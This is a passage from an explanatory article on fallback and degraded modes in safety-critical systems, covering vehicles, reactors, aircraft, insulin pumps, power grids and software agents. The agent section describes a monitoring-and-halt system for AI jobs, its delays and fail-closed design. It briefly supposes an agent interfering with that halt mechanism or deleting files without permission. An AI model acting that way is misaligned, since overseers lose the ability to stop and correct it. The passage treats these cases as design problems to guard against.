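| Drive to the next exit | 5 minutes | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Continue for an hour | 1 hour | 10⁻⁵ |
| Finish a long journey | 3 hours | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |

If the designer accepts a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of losing control after the first fault, a single remaining channel is enough for the first two fallbacks but not for the others. With two channels left, the chance of losing control during the three-hour fallback falls to about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, if the channels fail independently. A system with a short fallback can therefore need one fewer channel.

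Lala and Harper explain that only about 15 seconds of an automatic landing in zero visibility are critical. At 100 feet (30 metres), the pilot checks whether the system could still survive a fault, and breaks off the landing if it couldn't. Otherwise, the system has to keep working only for the few seconds until touchdown.

The calculation assumes that the spare was working when the first fault occurred. If a robotaxi tests its spare steering computer only at the start of a ten-hour shift, the chance that the spare has already failed unnoticed averages 5 × 10⁻⁵, about 600 times the chance that it fails during a 30-second stop. In that case, testing the spare more often reduces the risk far more than stopping faster. The failure rate may also rise after the first fault, for example because one steering motor now does the work of two.

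A shared cause of failure can outweigh all of this. If 1% of channel failures disable both channels at once, the first fault will leave no spare about 1 time in 100, however short the stop. As in the process-plant calculations, adding more identical channels would barely help.

Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, argue that designers should decide what a vehicle must do after a fault while choosing its hardware. A car that only has to stop needs less equipment that still works after a fault than one that has to keep driving, so duplicating everything may be wasteful. Their method first rejects every design that lacks a required ability, before or after a fault, then compares the costs of the rest. It also checks each direction around the vehicle separately, because a car can have plenty of sensors and still be blind on one side.

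The method was tested on a hypothetical Level 4 vehicle. Removing parts achieved little, while moving functions between parts or combining them gave more options. The best design cost 5.55% less over its lifetime. Because the vehicle and its costs were made up, that figure is weak evidence of real savings. The result still suggests that a carefully designed vehicle may not have many parts to spare.

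The same calculation helps with a question that Kröger and Brettin say the rules leave open. A car that has lost one of two power supplies still drives normally, but the next fault could leave it without steering. Based on the figures above, driving five minutes to an exit carries about one thirty-sixth of the risk of finishing a three-hour trip. Stopping immediately in a live lane would reduce this risk further but add a larger risk from traffic.

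### Design errors and diversity

Identical channels protect against random hardware faults because such faults rarely affect two channels at once, but a design error is present in every copy. Three identical programs that receive the same input produce the same wrong command, so voting doesn't detect the error. By 1994, Lala and Harper considered random hardware faults a solved problem and shared failures the main way a well-designed redundant computer fails.

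Diversity means using channels that differ in design, so that they are less likely to fail together. The Airbus A320 uses different software in different flight computers. For the Boeing 777, engineers first planned 12 processors of three types, programmed in three languages, but later reduced this to nine processors and one language. Slides from Purdue University, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, describe the result as three parallel channels, each with three different makes of processor. Kröger and Brettin write that a nuclear plant needs diesel generators of different designs, as well as more of them, to make a total loss of emergency power extremely unlikely.

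The more errors the versions share, the less diversity helps. Suppose a design error disables the first version once in 10 million hours, and one such error in ten also disables the second. Both then fail once in 100 million hours, which is a tenfold improvement but far less than two independent versions would achieve. Teams that work from the same specification will share its mistakes, and they may also make errors on the same difficult cases.

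Each extra version has to be written, tested and updated, which roughly multiplies the work. Diversity also makes voting harder. Identical programs with identical inputs should agree to the last bit, so any difference reveals a fault. Different programs may give slightly different answers that are both right, so the designer has to choose a tolerance wide enough to avoid false alarms but narrow enough to catch real faults. The right tolerance may change with the situation, since healthy channels differ more in a sharp turn than in level flight.

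Designers can also try to prevent shared errors. While specifying part of a fault-tolerant computer in mathematical form, Lala and Harper's colleagues found an omission that would have halted every channel at once. The inputs that triggered it were too unusual for normal testing to cover but could have occurred in practice. Lala and Harper recommend three layers of defence: avoid errors during design, remove them through testing, and tolerate the rest in operation. If each layer catches 99% of the errors that reach it, only one in a million gets through. They admit that this estimate isn't rigorous, and it assumes that an error which escapes one layer is no harder for the next to catch.

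### A ladder of degraded modes

A fail-degraded system needs less spare equipment because it does less after a fault. It might drive more slowly, avoid some roads or give up functions such as overtaking. Designers can arrange these options into modes ranked by capability, with one condition for moving down to each mode and another for moving back up.

The best-known version for automated vehicles is the *restricted operational domain*, which Colwell and colleagues proposed in 2018. Brettin and colleagues describe it as the part of the full operational design domain (ODD) in which a vehicle can still work with damaged equipment. For example, a car with a weakened radar may be unable to drive on motorways but still able to drive on city streets, so it might finish its trip.

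*Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) describes a scheme in which health monitors check the equipment and a manager uses their results to calculate the current restrictions. Another monitor checks whether the vehicle is within those restrictions, and a supervisor then chooses the operating mode, which may be an emergency manoeuvre. The paper favours combining this separate supervision with a driving system that accounts for its own remaining abilities when it plans. For example, a car with poor rear sensing would avoid lane changes without a supervisor having to forbid them.

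The following ladder is an invented example for a car whose forward sensors are deteriorating. In it, the car takes half a second to react and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, so it needs 181 metres to stop from 130 km/h.

| Mode | Step down to it when forward detection falls | What the car may do | Step back up when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full service | – | Use the whole ODD, up to 130 km/h | – |
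| Reduced speed | Below 185 m | Drive at up to 80 km/h | Detection stays above 200 m for a minute |
| Restricted domain | Below 75 m | Use only slow roads, at up to 50 km/h | Detection stays above 90 m for a minute |
| Minimal-risk stop | Below 35 m | Stop | A check confirms that the cause is gone |

The car steps down immediately but waits before stepping up. This delay and the gap between the two distances keep it from switching back and forth. Kröger and Brettin also mention "micro-ODDs", in which a fault-free vehicle drives more slowly because of uncommon conditions such as a freezing road.

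Stepping down also takes time. To slow from 130 to 80 km/h at the same braking rate, the car needs 3.5 seconds and about 100 metres. If its detection range suddenly drops to 80 metres, it will be going too fast to stop within that range until it has slowed enough. The designer has to count this period as part of the risk, and may need harder braking or a second sensor to cover it.

The car must be able to make a minimal-risk stop from every degraded mode, so a fault that threatens this ability should end the trip even if the car can still drive well. Limiting the time spent in a degraded mode also helps, because a car with no backup equipment left is more likely to fail the longer it keeps driving. Each additional mode gives engineers more combinations of faults and transitions to test, so a system with three well-tested degraded modes may be safer than one with ten.

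### Switching to a simpler controller

A learned controller, such as a neural network, may drive better than any program that engineers can prove safe. Lui Sha's Simplex architecture lets a system use such a controller without proof that it is safe. The learned controller normally runs the system. A monitor checks what it is about to do and, if necessary, hands control to a simple, verified controller while the system can still recover.

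In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha introduces the idea with a sorting example. A fast but unverified program sorts a list, and a simple check tests whether the result is in order and nothing is missing. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but proven program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct.

A monitor usually can't check whether a steering command is correct in this way. It can check whether the simple controller could still recover the system afterwards. If *R* is the set of states from which the simple controller can recover, and *x′* is the state that the proposed command would lead to, the rule is:

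*allow the command if x′ is in R; otherwise switch to the simple controller*

For example, a robot approaches a wall at 10 metres per second, and its simple controller can only brake, at 4 metres per second squared. The robot needs 12.5 metres to stop. At 12.9 metres from the wall, it can still stop in time, but if the complex controller holds its speed for another tenth of a second, it will be 11.9 metres away and unable to. The monitor therefore has to switch to the simple controller at 12.9 metres, while the robot is still safe, because waiting for an actual violation would always be too late.

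*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the simple controller doesn't have to do the same job as the complex one. It only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again. In Sha's aviation example, however, the simple controller does keep the aircraft flying. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's, and in Sha's view the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

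The simple controller must also keep working whatever goes wrong in the complex software. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, ran both on one chip but in isolated environments, and tested the design on a rover and an inverted pendulum. For the pendulum, they calculated an index that is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and reaches 1 at the edge of the region from which recovery is certain. The monitor switched from the neural network to the simple controller when the index reached 1, and switched back only when it fell below 0.1. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability, and the simple controller brought it back.

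### A learned controller on a delivery robot

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested Simplex on a wheeled parcel-delivery robot. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of its planned path. A neural network trained to imitate human driving steered it, and two simple path-following controllers, one slower and one faster, could take over.

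The researchers calculated in advance which positions and headings each simple controller could recover from, for different curves in the path. This took about 100 minutes per controller on a laptop. While driving, the monitor looked up the regions for the curves ahead, which took 0.03 milliseconds on average and at most 4.1, out of the 50 available for each decision. With both controllers, the monitor could intervene later, because the slower one could recover from larger errors and the faster one could then finish the recovery.

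In an idealised simulation, the team reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in each of 4,000 runs. The monitor predicted only one step (0.05 seconds) ahead, but the robot always stayed within the limit, with a largest error of 98 centimetres. On the real robot, the same one-step prediction let it stray by as much as 11 metres. The calculation had left out effects such as wheel slip and slow motors, so the monitor acted too late to keep the robot within the limit.

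Predicting further ahead solved most of the problem. With predictions half a second ahead, each simple controller on its own kept the robot within the limit, but with the pair, the robot still exceeded it in 3 of 43 interventions, by up to 11 centimetres. With predictions three-quarters of a second ahead, the largest error was 68 centimetres.

The team then let the neural network drive an urban test track three times, with a prediction horizon of 0.6 seconds. The simple controllers intervened about once per run, for about a second at most, and the robot never strayed more than 41 centimetres. These figures exclude interventions at the start and end of the track, which the researchers attribute to breaks in the path.

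This is good evidence that a simple controller can protect a learned one without constantly interrupting it. The evidence for the safety guarantee is weaker, because the proof applies to an idealised robot and the researchers found the margin the real one needed by trial and error. Three runs can't show how the robot would perform on a wet pavement or with a heavier load. The team suggests including wheel slip and motor delays in the calculation done in advance, which would replace some of the trial and error with proof.

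### Dangers the monitor misses and places the controller can't reach

A monitor can't respond to a danger that it doesn't detect. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe an earlier design, Perception Simplex, in which a simple lidar program looks for obstacles that a car's neural network has missed. Engineers can prove that it detects any obstacle whose height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *x* is the distance and *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the program. With invented values of 0.01 for *k* and 10 centimetres for *b*, the guarantee covers an object 60 centimetres high at 50 metres, but it covers a person lying in the road, about 30 centimetres high, only within 20 metres. To be sure of stopping in that distance, a car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared could drive no faster than about 45 km/h, even with no reaction time.

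Perception Simplex also has only one response, a full stop, even when steering around the obstacle would be better. Bansal and colleagues' newer design first reports to the main software which safety limit its plan would break and requests another plan. It overrides the main software only if the new plan also fails.

A physical fault can make the monitor's calculations wrong. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that the original design may fail when damage changes how the system responds. If the robot approaching the wall loses half its braking, it needs 25 metres to stop, but a monitor still set for 12.5 metres will act far too late. The monitor therefore needs current information about the brakes, or a region calculated for the worst damage the system is meant to survive.

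The proofs also assume that the simple controller always has a safe action available, and that this action leads to a state with another safe action. A pavement robot can usually satisfy this by stopping, but stopping may not be safe for a car in a fast lane, and an aircraft can't stop in flight. For such systems, the simple controller has to be able to drive or fly to a safe place, which makes it more complex and harder to verify.

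## Systems that cannot simply be stopped

When stopping immediately is unsafe, the designer has to decide what must keep running, for how long, and what the system should do instead of stopping.

| System | What must continue | For how long | What replaces an immediate stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor | Cooling of the fuel | Months or longer | Backup cooling, or cooling that needs no power |
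| Airliner | Controlled flight | Up to several hours | A diversion to a runway |
| Automated insulin pump | Insulin delivery | Until readings return or the patient takes over | A preset rate |
| Power grid | The balance of supply and demand, and a steady voltage | Always | Cutting off some customers to keep supplying the rest |
| Software agent | The step in progress, or the work of undoing it | Seconds to hours | A stop at a point from which work can resume |

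### Reactors and decay heat

Control rods stop a reactor's chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive products of earlier fission keep giving off heat. Touran (2011) puts this decay heat at 6–7% of full power immediately after shutdown and below 1% within a day. Engineers often estimate it with the Way-Wigner approximation:

*P(t) ≈ 0.066 × P₀ × [t<sup>−0.2</sup> − (t + T)<sup>−0.2</sup>]*

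Here P₀ is the power before shutdown, t is the number of seconds since shutdown, and T is the number of seconds the reactor had run. For a reactor that ran at 3,000 megawatts of heat for a year, T is about 31.5 million. One day after shutdown, t is 86,400, so the two terms in the brackets are 0.103 and 0.032. The difference, multiplied by 0.066, gives about 0.5% of full power, or 14 megawatts.

| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Decay heat | Boiling water it turns to steam |
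|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 32 MW | 14 kg a second |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 14 MW | 6 kg a second |
| 1 week | 0.25% | 7.6 MW | 3.4 kg a second |
| 30 days | 0.14% | 4.2 MW | 1.8 kg a second |

The formula may be misnamed, since Argonne National Laboratory could not find it in the Way and Wigner papers that a handbook cites as its source. Argonne also notes that similar formulas with other constants are common. Using 0.0622, another widely used constant, gives 13 megawatts of heat after a day instead of 14, which hardly affects the design of a fallback.

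The decline matters more, because it determines how long staff have if cooling stops. Suppose 100 tonnes of boiling water cover the fuel. If cooling fails an hour after shutdown, the water boils away in a little over two hours. A day after shutdown it lasts about four and a half hours, and a week after shutdown more than eight. Every hour of cooling therefore gives staff more time to respond to a later failure, but for weeks they would still have only a few hours.

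The Fukushima Daiichi accident in Japan began in March 2011, when an earthquake struck and the three reactors that were running shut down automatically, as intended. The plant lost its connection to the grid, and its emergency diesel generators started. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded most of the generators, the switchboards and some of the batteries. The plant had plenty of backup equipment, but much of it was low enough for the same wave to reach.

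Reactor 1 had a cooling system that needed no pump. Steam rose into pipes in a tank of cold water outside the reactor, condensed, and flowed back by gravity. Operators had been switching the system on and off to keep the reactor from cooling too quickly, and it was off when the wave arrived. The loss of battery power also made its isolation valves close. Designers had chosen this as the fail-safe response to a broken pipe, which would release radioactive steam, but it was the wrong response for a reactor that had lost all other cooling. Without working instruments, staff believed for hours that the system was running, and the fuel began to melt that evening.

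Steam-driven pumps kept reactors 2 and 3 cool for longer, about three days for reactor 2 and a day and a half for reactor 3. Both cores melted after the pumps stopped.

In the AP1000, the passively cooled reactor with the 72-hour claim, steam from the reactor condenses on the inside of a steel shell while water from a roof tank runs down the outside. In the 3,000-megawatt example, 72 hours of decay heat would boil away about 1,600 tonnes of water. The AP1000 is somewhat larger, and its tank holds about 3,000 tonnes.

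After a fault, a conventional plant needs generators, pumps and switchboards to work continuously for days, whereas a passively cooled one needs a few valves to open once. The designer can make those valves open when power fails, but must also check that no other protective function will close them, as one did at Fukushima.

A smaller reactor can lose its heat through its walls. In 2023, engineers at the Shidao Bay plant in China switched off the active cooling of two gas-cooled reactors, each running at 200 megawatts of heat, and both cooled down by themselves. A day after shutdown, such a reactor produces only about 1 megawatt of decay heat, spread through a large core that tolerates high temperatures. The design is less economical because it still needs a large vessel but produces only one-fifteenth of the heat of a 3,000-megawatt reactor.

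### Aircraft and the distance to a runway

An airliner's safe state is on the ground, which may be hours away. Regulators therefore require catastrophic system failures, those that make continued flight and landing impossible, to be "extremely improbable". Engineers interpret this as no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators also require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophic one.

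The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of these came from faults in aircraft systems, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided this rate equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion hours.

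Nobody can confirm such a rate by flying. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would take more than 300 years to reach a billion hours. Engineers have to calculate the rate from the failure rates of individual parts and the redundant designs described in the previous section. The result depends on whether those parts fail independently.

Regulators also limit how far an airliner can be from a runway in case an engine fails. In the United States, a twin-engine airliner needs special approval to fly more than 60 minutes from a suitable airport at its one-engine speed. Many aircraft have approval for 180 minutes, which is about 2,200 kilometres at 740 km/h. The Airbus A350 can be approved for up to 370 minutes.

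Suppose each engine fails with probability λ per hour, and the aircraft is D hours from a runway. In any hour, the chance that one of the two engines fails is about 2λ, and the chance that the other then fails before landing is about λD:

*rate of losing both engines ≈ 2λ × λD = 2λ²D*

US rules allow up to 0.02 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours for 180-minute approval, so λ is 2 × 10⁻⁵ and the rate of losing both engines is 2.4 per billion flight hours. For longer diversions, the rules halve the permitted shutdown rate. Even if D doubles to six hours, the rate of losing both engines falls to 1.2 per billion flight hours, because the formula squares λ but not D. These figures overstate the risk, since modern engines usually shut down much less often than the limit allows and an aircraft spends only part of a flight at its greatest distance from a runway.

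They also assume that failures are independent. In August 2001, an Air Transat Airbus A330 developed a fuel leak over the Atlantic after mechanics had fitted a mismatched part to one engine. The crew opened a valve between the two sides of the fuel system, and fuel for the good engine drained out through the leak. Both engines stopped, and the pilots glided the plane to a runway in the Azores. All 306 people on board survived. To reduce the risk of a single error disabling both engines, airlines on long-diversion routes avoid having the same mechanic do the same work on both.

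Other equipment has to last for the diversion too, however reliable the engines are. Cargo hold fire suppression must work for the diversion time plus 15 minutes, so an aircraft with 180-minute approval needs at least 195 minutes of protection.

Garmin's Emergency Autoland takes over small aircraft when the pilot cannot fly them. It chooses a runway based on distance, weather, runway length and fuel, then flies there, lands and brakes to a stop. It announces its plans by radio but cannot follow spoken instructions, so air traffic controllers have to keep other aircraft out of the way. According to The Air Current, pilots or passengers can start it with one button. It can also start automatically, for instance after the aircraft has spent some time in an emergency descent because of low cabin pressure.

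Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, and landed at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver (AIN, *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation*, 2025). The operator's chief executive said that Autoland started by itself after a cabin pressure problem (FLYING, *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*). Neither pilot was incapacitated. They put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system on (heise online, *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*).

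The flight showed that the whole sequence can work outside a test, even on an old aircraft. King Air Magazine reports that it dated from 1984 and had received Autoland only ten months earlier. But one success is weak evidence of reliability, since a system that failed half the time would have an even chance of succeeding on its first use. The pilots could also have taken over if Autoland had failed. The main evidence that Autoland can save a passenger whose pilot has collapsed is still Garmin's testing and certification work.

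Low oxygen can impair pilots without their noticing, so a system that activates only when they request help might activate too late. In this case, Autoland activated automatically, and pilots who were still alert could cancel it.

### Insulin pumps that lose their sensor

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lets the body use glucose. An automated pump measures glucose through a sensor under the skin, usually every five minutes, and adjusts the insulin to match. When the sensor fails or loses its radio link, the pump has to set a dose without a current glucose reading.

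Stopping an insulin pump is dangerous because the fast-acting insulin it delivers wears off within hours. Glucose then rises and acids build up in the blood, which can be fatal. Continuing at the latest automatic rate is also dangerous, because the pump may have raised that rate briefly to correct a high reading. Many pumps therefore return to a preset rate that the patient and doctor have chosen, some after about 20 minutes without glucose readings.

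The preset rate suits an ordinary day, and at other times it can be too high or too low. In an invented example, a patient has a preset rate of 1 unit an hour, but the automation has cut it to 0.2 because they need much less insulin during a long run. If the sensor then fails and the pump delivers the preset rate for two hours, the patient receives 1.6 units too many. Each extra unit lowers their glucose by 2.5 millimoles per litre, so it eventually falls by 4, for example from 7 to 3, which is low enough to cause confusion.

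Another patient with the same settings has flu and needs 1.8 units an hour. After five hours at the preset rate, they are 4 units short, and their glucose has risen from 7 to about 17.

Too much insulin usually does harm sooner than too little, which is a reason to choose a low fallback rate. The Omnipod 5 pump delivers the lower of two rates, the preset one and one based on the patient's recent insulin use. This protects a runner better than a patient with flu, who needs an alarm and a way to measure glucose by hand.

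Designers could also use the last glucose readings from before the sensor failed. If glucose was already low and falling, a short pause in delivery would be safer than the preset rate. Some pumps already pause when a working sensor reads low, but they limit the pause to two hours because a longer one, such as overnight, could leave the patient without insulin for too long.

The patient is the human backup, but may be asleep or too young to respond. The pump's preset insulin rate can also become outdated while the automation works well. If a child's insulin needs have grown by 40% since the settings were last changed, the automation may have compensated without anyone noticing. When the automation stops, the pump falls back to a rate that is now too low. Patients and doctors need to review the preset rate regularly, even if the pump rarely uses it.

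### Load shedding and the Iberian blackout

A power grid has to match generation to consumption from second to second. If a large power station fails, the remaining generators slow down, and the frequency of the alternating current falls below its normal value, which is 50 hertz in Europe. If it falls too far, other generators disconnect to avoid damage, which increases the shortage.

Automatic load shedding is meant to break this chain by cutting off customers. If demand is 30,000 megawatts and the grid suddenly loses 3,000 megawatts of generation, cutting off a tenth of demand restores the balance and keeps the rest supplied. In continental Europe, shedding generally starts when the frequency falls to 49 hertz and continues in steps down to 48. Portugal disconnects pumping stations first, then large customers whose supply the grid operator is allowed to interrupt, according to the Portuguese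 research institute INESC TEC (2025).

Load shedding solves a shortage of power, but the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed on 28 April 2025 because of high voltage. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, appointed a panel to investigate. The times below come from the panel's presentation, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), and from *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's summary of the panel's 472-page report.

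| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise in many parts of the Spanish grid |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency is falling, load shedding is under way, and Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of Europe |
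| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the grid collapses |

The collapse took 27 seconds from the first large disconnection. More than 50 million people lost power.

Voltage depends largely on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without delivering energy. Generators can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. Spanish wind and solar plants generally absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. When plants cut their output or disconnected, they absorbed less, so the voltage rose and caused more plants to disconnect.

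The grid had almost no margin to absorb this. Spain allowed its main 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. Some generators had protection that disconnected them below the required limit or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

Disconnecting is the fail-safe response for a single solar plant because it protects expensive equipment from overvoltage, but each disconnection made the fault on the grid worse. The designer of the plant's protection and the grid operator were judging the safety of different systems, as the makers of the steering motor and the car might in the first section. If every plant had to stay connected indefinitely, overvoltage could damage hundreds of them and leave the grid without generation for weeks. The grid operator therefore has to set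 a disconnection voltage and delay that the equipment can withstand, and then check that each plant follows them.

The investigators found that load shedding had worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. It may have made the overvoltage worse. Cutting off customers reduced the load on the lines, which tends to raise their voltage, according to the Spanish government's report as described by Enlit. A fallback that responds only to frequency can't adjust for this effect.

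Staff had begun measures that might have helped, but these needed far more time. After damping two earlier oscillations in the European grid, the Spanish grid operator decided to start another conventional power station to help control voltage. This would have taken an hour and a half, according to Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025). Operators could also lower the voltage with large coils called shunt reactors, but had to connect them by hand. At 12:32, only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, partly because operators had disconnected some of them when the oscillations made the voltage too low.

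In the investigators' simulations, more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia from heavy rotating machinery, which slows changes in frequency, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe. This weakens the argument that the inertia of more conventional generators would have saved the grid, although those generators can also help control voltage.

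The investigators recommend automatic switching of shunt reactors, generators that respond to voltage, and emergency plans that react to fast voltage changes as well as low frequency. They also want load shedding to account for local solar power. If a district uses 20 megawatts and its rooftop panels generate 15, cutting it off relieves the grid of only 5. If the panels generate 25, cutting it off deprives the grid of 5 megawatts it needs.

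Load shedding should leave most customers with power, but in the Iberian blackout, according to Digital Substation, Spain lost all 25,638 megawatts of its demand and Portugal all 5,900. Restoration took up to 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal, and several attempts to restart parts of the Spanish grid from their own power stations failed. A total shutdown is a poor fallback even for the grid itself, because many power stations need electricity to start.

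### Halting software agents

A software agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by running programs, editing files or sending messages. Halting one is physically easy but may leave its work half done. Suppose an agent is moving an online shop's customer records to a new database.

| Step | If the agent halts during or just after it | How to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the records | The old database still works | Delete the partial copy or continue it |
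| Check the copy | The old database still works | Repeat the check |
| Switch the shop's servers to the new database | Some servers may save orders in the old database and others in the new one | Switch back, then merge the orders |
| Delete the old database | The only other copy is gone | Restore a backup, if there is one |

A *checkpoint* is a saved record of a state from which work can safely resume. The end of the second step is a good place for one. If a halt comes during the switch, the system can return to that checkpoint, but it must also handle any orders that arrived in the meantime. Saving more often reduces the work lost in a halt but takes more time. An agent that saves every 30 minutes loses 15 minutes of work on average, and one that saves every 10 minutes loses 5.

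Designers can also make steps reversible. For example, the agent can make the old database read-only and delete it a month later, once someone has confirmed that the new one works. Putting irreversible steps last and requiring approval for them helps, because a halt before that point then does little harm.

Some steps affect the outside world and can't be reversed exactly. For those, programmers define a *compensating action* that makes up for the effect, such as a refund after a payment or a correction after a mistaken email. Compensation is weaker than reversal because a refund returns the money but doesn't undo a rent payment the customer missed in the meantime. Compensation can also fail or run twice. Ordinary payments can repeat too. If the agent halts after paying a supplier but before recording the payment, it may pay again when it resumes. Giving each payment a unique number lets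 the bank reject the duplicate.

A halt also does not always take effect immediately. Bedhiafi (2025), a moderator on a Microsoft forum, explains that cancelling a background job on the company's Azure OpenAI service is only "best effort", and that the job may still finish.

OpenAI has built a stronger mechanism for its own research. Its *Control Room*, from November 2026, describes a central system that tracks jobs in which AI models train, are evaluated or process data. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the halt works. Another model monitors each job's reasoning and actions, and can raise an alarm or pause the job directly. Control Room then marks the job as stopped and rejects its next request for model output. The delay occurs because temporarily stored permissions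 can remain valid for a while after the order. OpenAI aims to make the halt immediate.

An agent that acts every 2 seconds could take 17 more actions during a 35-second halt. The full response time also includes detection and decision, as in the timing formula for plants and trains. If the monitor takes a minute to detect a problem and pauses the job itself, the response takes 95 seconds. If a person takes five minutes to decide, the response takes more than six and a half minutes, and a faster halt would barely shorten it.

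Refusing further output also doesn't stop a program that the agent has already started on another computer. The operator needs to stop that program separately or withdraw its access to files and networks. Withdrawing access abruptly can leave more work half done, so the operator has to weigh that damage against whatever the agent might do in the meantime.

If Control Room fails, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the system refuses all requests from the jobs Control Room covers until service returns. This design resembles the plant valve that closes when it loses power. It matters more here because a capable agent might try to interfere with the mechanism that can halt it, and under this design, disabling Control Room would also stop the agent.

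Under this design, one fault can halt all of OpenAI's most advanced research jobs at once. The design is still reasonable for research, because a training job can restart from a checkpoint and the public doesn't depend on it from minute to minute. It would be harder to justify for agents that dispatch ambulances. Those agents would need a simpler service to take over, or a way to finish urgent cases before stopping.

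The designer must also decide who cleans up after a halt. An agent that stopped because of a power cut can probably resume and complete its own compensating actions. But if someone halted an agent for deleting files without permission, letting it repair the damage would give it the same access again, so a person or a simple, separate program should make the repairs, using a record of actions that the agent can't change.

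Old instructions can cause trouble even when no agent has misbehaved. OpenAI's status page describes an outage that began with a protective pause in the software that assigns computers to models. During the pause, other automatic systems kept queuing changes based on information that was going out of date. When the pause ended, all the changes ran at once and took many model servers out of service, which disrupted several models for about 30 minutes. A safer design would discard the queue or check each change against current conditions, then apply any remaining changes a few at a time.

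## Leaving the fallback state and counting its whole risk

A fallback ends only when the system is back in service or someone has removed it. The OpenAI outage in the previous section happened at this stage, when the return to normal after a protective pause went wrong. Restarting a process plant after a trip is risky too. With automated vehicles, people usually become involved again at this point, because someone has to decide whether a stopped car can drive on and may have to fetch it.

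### Stay, limp or rejoin traffic

Kröger and Brettin describe three choices for a remote operator, who can leave the car where it is, have it "limp" to a better place, or return it to traffic. The right choice depends on where the car stopped and whether the cause was a fault, the limits of its operational design domain (ODD) or an unexpected event. The table simplifies their suggestions, which they offer as a starting point for discussion, not a solution.

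| Where the car stands | After a fault | At the edge of the ODD, or after an unexpected event |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway lane | See whether it can limp to the shoulder | Check immediately, with very high priority, whether it can drive on |
| Motorway shoulder | Rejoin traffic if it can. Otherwise stay or limp to an exit | Stay, limp to an exit, or rejoin once conditions allow |
| Lane of an urban or rural road | Move aside, unless moving adds risk | Move aside slowly, unless driving outside the ODD is too risky |
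| Side of an urban or rural road | Stay while someone arranges a repair | Stay, or rejoin once the cause has gone |

Moving the car can make things worse. The operator may lose the connection halfway, or the fault may make the car swerve into the next lane and stop there. Drivers who have seen the car standing still may not expect it to move.

Even a fully working car may be safer staying on a motorway shoulder. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 18 seconds to reach 130 km/h. A vehicle approaching at that speed gains 326 metres on it in that time, so the car needs at least that much clear road behind it unless it can build up speed on the shoulder. On a 50 km/h road, it needs only about 48 metres.

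The operator has to judge all this mainly from what the stopped car transmits. A car with a failed power supply or blocked cameras may send very little, just when the operator needs the most information. Kröger and Brettin also expect operators to make mistakes because a call may come after hours of inactivity, or while they are already looking after other vehicles. They find it paradoxical that engineers automate driving to eliminate human error, then give the hardest cases back to a person.

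### What the scenario trees found

Kröger and Brettin drew *scenario trees* to explore what can happen after a stop. Each tree starts with one cause and branches at yes-or-no questions until every path reaches an end state. They worked through five of their nearly 30 causes in two brainstorming sessions with up to eight participants.

A simplified, invented tree for a car that has lost one of its two power supplies might ask three questions:

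1. Does the remote connection still work?
2. Does the operator recognise the fault?
3. Does the other power supply last until the next exit?

If all the answers are yes, the car limps to the exit. Otherwise, someone has to retrieve it. Three questions allow up to eight paths, and ten allow up to 1,024. Kröger and Brettin had to make many assumptions to keep their trees manageable.

In most of the cases they examined, the car could start its minimal-risk manoeuvre safely and reach a minimal risk condition (MRC). In some, it would have kept driving while breaking traffic rules or exceeding its design limits, so they asked whether someone outside the car needs to monitor it continuously. Many paths ended with the car returning to the road temporarily, sometimes with partly defective automation, which gives the operator more responsibility. They also identified possible small improvements, such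 as smarter door locks.

The trees contain no probabilities, so they show what could happen but not how often. Suppose the answers in the invented example are yes 95%, 90% and 99% of the time. All three are yes in about 85% of cases, so someone has to fetch about 15 cars in every 100. A manufacturer could use trees like these to plan its recovery service, but would need operating data to estimate the probabilities.

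The EU leaves the procedures for partly defective cars to the manufacturer's operating manual, so two manufacturers could give operators opposite instructions for the same fault.

### Who may end the stop

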